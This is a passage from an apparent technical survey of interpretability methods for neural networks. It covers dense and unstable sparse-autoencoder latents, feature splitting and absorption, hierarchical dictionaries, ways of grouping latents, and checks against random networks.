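The weights are consistent with erasing, but Gurnee and colleagues list this pattern among the results they don't fully understand. To show that such a neuron erases an earlier result, researchers would have to ablate the neuron and check that the result then survives into later layers. Until then, "erases" and "strengthens" are guesses based on the geometry of the weights, with weaker support than the labels for confidence or attention.

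### Latents that are active much of the time

Training pushes sparse autoencoders towards latents that are rarely active, but some latents are active on 10–50% of all tokens. The text that activates them seldom has an obvious common subject, and some researchers have tried to remove these latents by changing the training objective. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and argues that many dense latents reflect something real in the model.

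In their main test, on Gemma 2 2B, they removed from the activations every direction that the dense latents span, then trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared. So dense latents come from the activations, and not just from the training method.

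Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to cover both ends of a quantity that varies around a middle value. A catalogue should probably list such a pair as one entry.

Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. In early layers, others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in". At layer 25, close to the output, 40% of the dense latents read largely from the directions that hardly affect token scores. Ablating some of these changed the entropy of the predictions much more than ablating random latents did. For one pair, most of the change disappeared when the researchers froze the rescaling step, as with the entropy neurons.

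Another 20% of the dense latents at this layer raise or lower the output scores of tokens that share a first letter. GPT-2's universal neurons include similarly labelled "alphabet neurons", but those respond to the first letter of the *current* token.

One group of latents, in the middle layers, seems to take its meaning from the context. For example, one pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one latent of a pair and asked a judge model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge was undecided in about 4% of cases when the examples came from the text being continued, and in 71% when they came from other texts. The latents may act as slots for whatever is under discussion, in which case no fixed description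 of their content could be right. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they instead track some general property nobody has recognised.

Overall, the researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of the rest may be mixtures of rarer features.

### Reading a latent's role from its weights

Sun and colleagues studied an unusual minority of latents. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied one procedure to every latent in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It needs no text, only the weights. Each latent has an encoder vector e, which reads the stream, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the stream. With E as the matrix of input-token vectors, and leaving out the rescaling steps, they compute

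- input tokens: E e, which shows the tokens that tend to activate the latent
- output tokens: U d, which shows the tokens the latent promotes
- attention: W_Q d and W_K d for each head in the next layer, which show how the latent changes what its position looks for and how strongly it attracts attention from later positions

A latent has token meaning, in their sense, if its list of token scores passes three tests. The top ten tokens must be spelled alike, the model's vectors for them must be similar, and the scores must be concentrated on a few of the top 100 tokens. One latent that passes promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Another promotes "Ex", "EX" and "exh", so a shared spelling can be enough.

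On average across layers, 24.0% of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B passed on their output tokens. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. None of the three measures has a natural gap between good and bad values, so Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model and used it in all layers. In that layer, at most 50% of latents can pass, whatever they mean. If the three measures were unrelated, 12.5% would pass. Moving the cutoffs changes the average share fivefold:

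| Latents that each cutoff excludes in the reference layer | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| Lowest 50% (the chosen cutoff) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Lowest 75% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The three quarters of Gemma's latents that fail may therefore still be meaningful. A latent for legal prose, for example, could fail because it makes hundreds of different words slightly more likely.

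The pattern across layers is more robust, with nearly the same shape at all these cutoffs. In Gemma, the share that passes is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, the two ends of this U-shape appear in separate measures. The share with coherent input tokens starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the layers, while the share with coherent output tokens starts near zero and climbs above 50% in the last layer. Gemma uses one matrix both to read and to score tokens, so a latent that recognises a token also appears to promote it. Llama uses separate matrices, which makes it possible to see that early latents recognise tokens and late ones predict them. A test that used only output tokens would miss the link between Llama's early latents and particular tokens.

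As a check, Liu and Deng showed Llama-3-70B-Instruct the top five tokens of each sampled latent and asked whether the tokens had one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed with the three tests at κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the sample contained only latents that passed all three tests or failed all three, so this figure doesn't measure agreement on the many latents that pass one or two, which are the hardest to classify.

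They then checked whether the weights predict what happens when the model runs. In eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took up to 100 latents that had passed, found the text that activates each one most, and set the latent to zero at its peak in that text. This typically changed the score of the latent's top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparison latents that had failed all three tests, the change was at most about 0.13. When they paired passing latents with comparison latents, the passing one had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs.

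Measuring the effect on the first latent's own top token favours that latent, but removing it also changed the predictions as a whole far more. A more serious problem is that the researchers matched the lengths of the two decoder vectors but not the activations that multiply them. The first latent was at its peak activation and the comparison latent was merely active, so some of the gap may come from removing a larger vector.

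For attention, Liu and Deng simulated every latent competing for the attention of every other. A latent is a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of its attention to ten others. About 54% of the latents in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama. A latent is a key hub if it receives on average more than 25% of the attention of the ten latents that attend to it most. Only 6% of latents in Gemma-2-9B and 1% in Llama are key hubs. These shares also depend on the cutoffs, and in a real text only a few hundred latents compete at once. Removing a specialist disturbed its head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison latent, and removing a hub disturbed it 9 to 37 times as much. The comparison has the same weakness as before, though ratios in the hundreds or thousands would be hard to explain by activation size alone.

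In Gemma, latents without token meaning (those with no readable list of tokens) tend to take part in attention more than latents with it, although the two groups overlap a lot. So at least some latents without token meaning help determine which positions the next layer attends to. In Llama's early layers, the relationship can reverse, perhaps because recognising words there depends heavily on attention.

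### What a model can report

A line's length or a passage's language can influence a model's output without the model being able to state it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposed separating representations that a model can put into words and reason with from those that serve only automatic processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

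To find the reportable part, they measured how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the final stream at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Multiplying an activation by J and then by U gives a list of words that the activation would tend to make the model say at some point, in an average context. Each word has its own direction in the layer. The researchers call combinations of a small number of these directions, usually up to 25, the J-space.

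The researchers chose these directions for their effect on words, so we would expect them to influence what the model says. More surprisingly, the directions also carry reasoning steps that the model doesn't state. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the "spider" direction appears in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar problems, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

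They also split a model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for 6–7% of the variance. When the model had to think of an item and name it, replacing the inside part with another item's brought that other item into the top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the outside part, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

The clearest evidence for two kinds of processing comes from giving the model different tasks with the same text. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

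They repeated the test with character counting, which Claude 3.5 Haiku does with a curve in its activations. While Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping number directions didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same kind of swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A catalogue sorted by function therefore needs at least two entries for line length, rather than the one it would have if sorted by input, because the model uses one form to break lines and another to answer questions.

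Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. The most severe version, which covered the most layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Anthropic adds that the model could still converse normally. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

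The J-space behaves this way only from just over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end, where its contents turn into the next token. It explains at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Most dictionary latents lie largely outside it, and these mainly handle syntax and bookkeeping.

The boundary between flexible and automatic processing is less clear than these examples suggest. The researchers can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space, and they say one could define automatic tasks as those that don't. The claim that automatic tasks don't use the J-space would then be true by definition. The method also has directions only for single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea with no short name may not appear at all, even if the model can explain it in a sentence.

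## Grouping thousands of units into kinds

Olah's group could sort InceptionV1's early neurons by hand, but a large dictionary would take too long. At three minutes per unit, a dictionary of 36,864 latents would take one person about a year of full-time work, and many dictionaries are larger. Researchers therefore either let a program propose groups or write a list of kinds themselves and have people or models assign each unit to one. A program that proposes groups needs a measure of how similar two latents are, and the groups it finds depend largely on that measure.

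### Similar directions

The quickest method uses only the dictionary's vectors, and groups latents whose vectors point in similar directions. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied it to ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins, with one token for each amino acid. One cluster contained three latents for the binding site of kinases, a family of enzymes. Each latent was most active at a slightly different place in the site. Another cluster contained three latents for a barrel-shaped structure. One responded only to the barrels of a particular family of receptors, and the other two responded to barrels more broadly.

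So similar directions can show that latents are related, but not whether they are variants of one thing or a general case and a special one. Directions can also be similar for irrelevant reasons. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of latents separated by the same step. For example, the step from Austria to Vienna should match the step from Switzerland to Bern. At first they found mostly noise. In the early activations of the model they studied, Gemma-2-2B, the differences between words depended heavily on word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names. The matching steps became far clearer once they removed the effects of word length and similar distractions.

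The method can also separate latents that belong together, such as those for a circular feature. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, for a genome model, a graph-based map organised related concepts better than a map built from the dictionary's weights.

### Activity in the same texts

Li and colleagues also grouped about 16,000 latents without looking at their directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B, cut them into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which latents were active in each block. Their best measure of association was the phi coefficient:

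φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of blocks in which both latents are active, b and c are the numbers in which only one or only the other is active, and d is the number in which neither is active. Suppose each latent is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they are unrelated, they should both be active in about 10 blocks, and φ is 0. If they are both active in 60, φ is 0.56. A simpler measure, the fraction of blocks in which the latents are both active or both inactive, would give the unrelated pair 0.82, because rare latents are usually inactive together.

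When the researchers asked for two groups, they got one for code and mathematics and one for English prose. When they asked for three, the prose group split roughly into short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers. These groups matched those based on direction 954 standard deviations better than chance. That rules out coincidence, but with so many latents even a modest match would be many standard deviations from chance, so the figure doesn't measure how closely the two groupings agree.

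The groups are closer to subjects than to kinds. A latent for the Python keyword "def" and one for closing brackets would probably land together because both are active in code, although they do different jobs. The grouping also depends on the length of the blocks. Latents for Monday and Tuesday are rarely active on the same token but often occur in the same document, so they seem to exclude each other in very short blocks and to belong together in long ones. And since the researchers choose the number of groups, the method can't determine how many kinds there are. Li and colleagues ask whether there is a right scale at which to study latents.

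### Similar descriptions

If every latent has a description, a program can group the descriptions by meaning. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, did this for 36,864 latents from a late layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT5-mini described each latent from the 16 passages that activated it most. A second model turned each description into a vector, and a mapping program placed similar vectors near each other on a map. The map has several levels, so a user can start with a few representative latents and then expand the region around one of them. An analyst named the broad regions by hand.

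In the punctuation region, this led to a rare latent for dashes and list markers that would be easy to miss in a flat list. The method also groups latents that share a meaning but never occur in the same text.

Any fault in the descriptions carries over to the map. The prompt to GPT5-mini marked the active token with double angle brackets, and some of the descriptions mention the brackets. One refers to tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and one of the map's small clusters is partly about placeholder markers like these. That part of the map probably reflects the prompt more than it reflects SmolLM2. Several other latents have nearly identical descriptions about arrows and bullets in menus. These latents could be real duplicates, or the descriptions could be too vague to tell them apart.

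### Similar effects

Grouping by effect puts latents together if they change the output, or later layers, in the same way. For example, Liu and Deng used weights to assign roles such as attracting attention from later positions. Of these methods, only grouping by effect would reliably put the apostrophe latent with others that promote "s", but it doesn't show when a latent is active.

Correlating two latents' effects on all token scores can hide a similarity between them. Bricken and colleagues compared two latents, from two copies of a small model, that are both active on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS One* in citations. The latents' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on token scores were negatively correlated. Both latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next, but they also have small effects on thousands of other tokens. These small effects look like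 noise, and together they dominate the correlation. The researchers then counted only each latent's effect on the token that actually came next in the text. By this measure, latents with similar activations mostly had similar effects.

### Coding against a written scheme

A program's clusters have no names, and nothing guarantees that they correspond to kinds that anyone needs. The alternative comes from the social sciences. Researchers write down the kinds with a rule for each, two people code the same units separately, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance:

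κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Percentage agreement alone isn't enough, because it doesn't account for chance. Suppose two coders sort 200 latents into "surface form" and "meaning" and agree on 160, or 80%. If each coder uses each label half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If both coders instead use "meaning" for 90% of the latents, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the same 80% agreement gives a κ of about −0.11. All 160 agreements are then about "meaning", and the coders never agree that a latent responds to surface form.

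In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts agreed on the category of 84.2% of latents (κ = 0.79), and a third expert settled the rest. This agreement is good, but both experts had seen GPT-4o's suggested categories, and two people who follow the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong. It would be safer to show experts the suggestions only after they have chosen a category themselves.

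Annotators agree less when the question is subtler. For *From Input to Output* (2026), annotators had evidence about what each latent responds to and what it promotes, and judged whether the two were equivalent, shifted or unconnected. They agreed on 70% of latents (κ = 0.576).

A model can do the first pass of sorting a whole dictionary, as GPT-4 did for Guo and colleagues. They report a κ of 0.81 in the human check but 0.58 for the leftover category, so people agree less about which latents fit none of the other categories. They also acknowledge that language models may share biases, which a high κ between two models wouldn't reveal.

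### Matching against a biological database

Both clustering and coding depend on somebody's judgement about what belongs together. Researchers who study protein models can use biologists' judgement. Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed proteins, marks which amino acids belong to binding sites, structural motifs and other regions, and nobody made these annotations with language models in mind.

Simon and Zou compared ESM-2's latents with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. They scored each pair by F1, which combines precision P (the share of a latent's activations that fall inside the concept) with recall R (the share of the concept that the latent finds):

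F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One latent is active at two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test data and nowhere else. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is only 0.011 and its F1 0.02, because each domain is hundreds of amino acids long. The researchers therefore counted a domain as found if the latent was active anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. This rule scores narrow latents more fairly, but it makes the labels too broad. For example, the InceptionV1 unit that seemed to detect whiskers would get an excellent score for "cat".

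In the best layer, 2,548 latents scored above 0.5 for some concept, both in the data used to choose the pairs and in separate test data. (*From conservation scores to language models*, a later review, gives 2,309.) Up to 143 concepts had a match. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained new dictionaries, no latent matched a biological concept, though hundreds still matched single amino acids. The biological matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, while latents for single tokens can come from the input alone.

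At most 46 neurons in a layer matched a concept, and they covered 15 concepts. The raw counts exaggerate the dictionary's advantage, because a layer has 10,240 latents but only 320 neurons. About 25% of the latents matched a concept, compared with at most about 14% of the neurons. The comparison is also limited because these "neurons", like those in the BERT study, are coordinates of a layer's output, not hidden units of an MLP. The wider range of concepts the latents matched is better evidence for the dictionary than the number of matching latents.

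Researchers have found similar matches in genome models. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested Evo2 against human annotations, and latents beat its raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, with F1 above 0.7 in 26 of those. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* lists representations for boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, sites where regulatory proteins bind, and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes.

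A match shows that a latent and an annotation coincide, but not that the latent matters. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* offers some evidence that annotated latents can matter. Proteins lost more function in laboratory tests when a mutation pushed an annotated latent below its normal activation at more positions. The researchers had not used those tests to train the dictionary.

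Even in biology, the list has gaps. Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of ESM-2's latents across layers. Some apparent errors by latents were due to labels missing from the database. For example, one latent was highly active on a protein with no label for a motif called the Nudix box, while every other protein that strongly activated the latent had the label. A second database confirmed that the protein contains the motif. The list also leaves out some distinctions, such as the one Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) draw between generic latents and latents specific to one protein family.

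Language has no reference as good as Swiss-Prot. Texts labelled with parts of speech, names and topics can identify some kinds, but no grammar or encyclopedia has an entry for "the" in mathematical prose, or for a unit that promotes "app" after "n". Disagreements are also harder to settle than they are for proteins, where a laboratory can test whether one binds zinc. No experiment outside the model can decide whether "wait" in a worked solution counts as a word, a style or a step in reasoning.

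### When one latent becomes several

The list of latents changes with the size of the dictionary, so it may not be a reasonable place to start. When Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 latents, one covered Base64 strings. With 4,096 latents there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more, an effect called feature splitting.

Two of the three latents were easy to understand, since one activates more on letters and the other more on digits. They predict much the same tokens, except that the digit latent rarely predicts another digit, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. So splitting can reveal distinctions that nobody expected the model to make. The number of "Base64 features" also depends as much on the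 dictionary as on the network, so a catalogue should count families as well as latents.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) detected splitting by training classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from one latent, then two, then three. They counted the feature as split if adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital "L" and another for small "l". They see little harm in this split because both latents are easy to find.

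### When a general latent goes quiet

They found a worse problem in another dictionary for the same model. Latent 6510 seems to respond to words that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't activate on "short". A second latent, 1085, activates on "short" in its various spellings. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's is, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the stream. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. They call this absorption, because the specific latent had absorbed part of the general feature.

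This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions s and t, each of length 1, and the model represents the word "short" as s + t. A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If the second latent instead points along s + t, rescaled to length 1, it can reconstruct the vector by itself with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. In that dictionary, the "starts with S" latent activates on words that start with S, except "short".

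In a toy dataset with four known features, a dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly activates in its place.

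Absorption harms a catalogue more than splitting does because it hides the link between the general entry and the specific one. Although "short" starts with S, the "short" latent and the "starts with S" latent are never active together on that word, and their directions are only weakly similar. A program that groups latents by joint activity or similar directions would probably place them far apart.

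### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

Matryoshka dictionaries, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training so that general latents have to stay general. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents for Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 latents must rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes:

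loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the sizes m

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. If the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later, the reconstruction from the first 2,048 doesn't include the "short" latent. "Starts with S" then has to be active on the word "short", or that reconstruction is less accurate.

With about 40 latents active per token, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard dictionary. It needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the standard dictionary. Its reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of the variance instead of 72%), and training took about 50% longer. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary's latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once another latent specialised in that name. A Matryoshka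 dictionary kept a general latent without such exceptions, alongside its latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

A Matryoshka dictionary puts general latents before specific ones but doesn't record which specific latent belongs under which general one. Researchers usually infer this afterwards from activation coverage, the share of a specific latent's activations during which the general one is also active. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. One latent responds to expressions of time such as "today" and "weekdays", and another responds to "Republican" and "Democrat". Coverage makes the second a perfect child of the first, because the time latent is weakly active on the same tokens. A latent that is active on a fifth of all tokens gets even more false children.

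They therefore added a second condition: the parent's and child's vectors must both point in the direction of the child's concept, which they estimate with a separate classifier. The political latent fails this condition because the time latent contributes almost nothing to the idea of a party. Their Tree SAE assigns each latent a parent during training, lets it be active only when its parent is, and uses all the levels together to reconstruct the activation. On GPT-2 small, it found substantially more pairs that met both conditions than Matryoshka and other dictionaries did. Its rates of absorption and splitting were similar to Matryoshka's, and its reconstruction was better. Latents with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they covered different cases. But many latents never became active, and some pairs in the tree still failed the second condition.

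A tree may also be the wrong shape. "Lily" is a female name, a flower and a word that starts with "L", but in a tree it can sit under only one of these. Bricken and colleagues found that latents from a small dictionary both split and merge as the dictionary grows. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lattice instead, where an entry can sit below several others. This suits a catalogue better, since the entry for "Lily" can list all three parents. A dictionary that enforces a tree is still useful for suggesting the first parent.

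### Misfits and the catalogue entry

Coders in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* choose the dominant category if several apply to a latent, and "Uncategorized" if the evidence supports no single interpretation. Using one label per latent makes counting simple and may not distort averages much, since Guo and colleagues got qualitatively the same results when they gave each latent a probability for every type. But someone who looks up a single latent needs to know about its other roles, so an entry should record its main kind and any others.

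A unit may be left "uncategorized" because nobody saw a pattern, because the coders disagreed, or because the pattern is clear but the scheme has no kind for it. The last group is the most valuable. High-low frequency detectors would have been in it, and so would a cluster of ESM-2 latents for sugar-transferring enzymes that Swiss-Prot concepts didn't label. If this group grows, the cataloguer should add a kind and recode the earlier units. All uncategorized units should stay in the total. If 300 of 1,000 latents respond to code and 200 fit no kind, the share for code is 30%, but leaving out the 200 would raise it to 37.5%.

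An entry needs fields for the input and effect, the evidence for each, and related entries. The example below shows these fields for the latent that Chanin and colleagues studied.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and place | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream, layer 3 |
| Unit | Latent 6510 in a dictionary of about 16,000, with 59 active per token on average |
| Responds to | Words that start with "S" |
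| Test and score | F1 of 0.81 on single tokens made of English letters |
| Known exceptions | Silent on "short" |
| Effect | Helps the model name a word's first letter |
| Form | One direction |
| Main kind, other kinds | Spelling; none known |
| Related entries | Latent 1085 ("short"), which absorbs part of this feature |
| Coders and agreement | None yet |

For a curved feature, the related entries matter more than the latent's own description. Bhalla and colleagues argue that tools should treat the whole group of latents as the unit, so each counting latent should point to an entry for the character count. Each entry also has to name the dictionary, because "latent 6510" would be a different latent in another dictionary for the same layer.

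## Testing whether the kinds belong to the network or to the method

The entry for latent 6510 describes a latent in one dictionary. If someone trained another dictionary on the same activations and found no latent for words that start with "S", the entry might reflect the first dictionary's training run more than Gemma-2-2B. The same doubt applies to kinds of features. To see which features and kinds still appear, researchers have varied the dictionary's random starting weights, its size and the network it is trained on, and have even used untrained networks.

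### Training the dictionary again

Training a dictionary starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired the latents one to one to make the paired vectors as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

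The cutoff of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But it still allows quite different vectors to match. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, and only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on detection. The most similar latent in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words.

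The overlap also depends on how the dictionaries are trained. It was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with the older penalty on the sum of activations overlapped more than TopK dictionaries, which keep the k strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero.

### What recurs when single latents don't

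Two seeds can't show whether a missing latent is usually missing or was just unlucky. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary they computed

p = (number of other dictionaries with a matching latent) / 95

They called a latent stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About half of the latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable. The average p was about 0.75, so a latent had, on average, about a 75% chance of a match in any one other dictionary. This is much higher than 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, and their dictionaries were smaller and came from a different model. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

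The unstable latents contribute less to reconstruction and next-token prediction. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage on both measures. The descriptions differ too. A typical stable latent responds to "so as to" and similar phrases, and a typical unstable one to words that begin with "Tor". After being shown 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 classified new latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

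Single unstable latents rarely reappear, but together their directions occupy roughly the same dimensions in every dictionary, and fewer dimensions than the directions of stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. They gave 80 features general directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. Dictionaries found the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So a dictionary can locate a region of activation space reliably and still divide it differently on each run, as Bhalla and colleagues suggested for curves. The experiment doesn't prove that all unstable latents in GPT-2 arise this way.

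A dictionary can achieve good reconstruction before its list of features has settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data. On Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as dictionaries trained on 500 million. But by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, only 2% of the latents in a TopK-style dictionary trained on 5 million tokens matched the larger run. The share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. With the older penalty, it rose from 28% to 47%. In two of the three example pairs the paper prints, both latents have the same position number, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. If so, independent runs might overlap even less.

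### Changing the dictionary's size

Many researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of items that can't be divided further. They tested the last two properties using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 and two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, one with 16,384 latents and one with 32,768.

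To test whether a dictionary was complete, they inserted single latents from a larger dictionary into it. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary now represents the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace an old one instead. Both cases were common. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of them responds to "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's.

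Larger dictionaries therefore find new features, but they also combine old ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even though "blue square" adds no information to "blue" and "square".

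To see how often this happens, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary of 2,304 items on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a large dictionary. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital "E". Given only the descriptions of such items, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The items also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

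This is good evidence that many latents are mixtures, but it doesn't show that the network has no feature for Einstein. The second dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the vectors, and the rest may include something specific to him. Also, the fact that a vector can be split into parts doesn't show that later layers use the parts separately. Testing that would require changing the "Germany" part of the Einstein latent and checking whether only the model's answers about Germany changed.

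### Running the procedure on an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

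Dictionaries are one of these methods. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers. A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether the right tokens are marked. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored better in the smallest. In many settings, reconstruction measures such as explained variance also failed to separate trained from random networks.

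The descriptions of the random networks' latents may be accurate. Random weights scramble the vector for "cat" in much the same way each time, so a dictionary can learn the resulting direction, which "the word 'cat'" then accurately describes. But an accurate description doesn't show that training gave the network this feature. When Heap and colleagues instead gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, the fuzzing scores fell almost to chance.

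They found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

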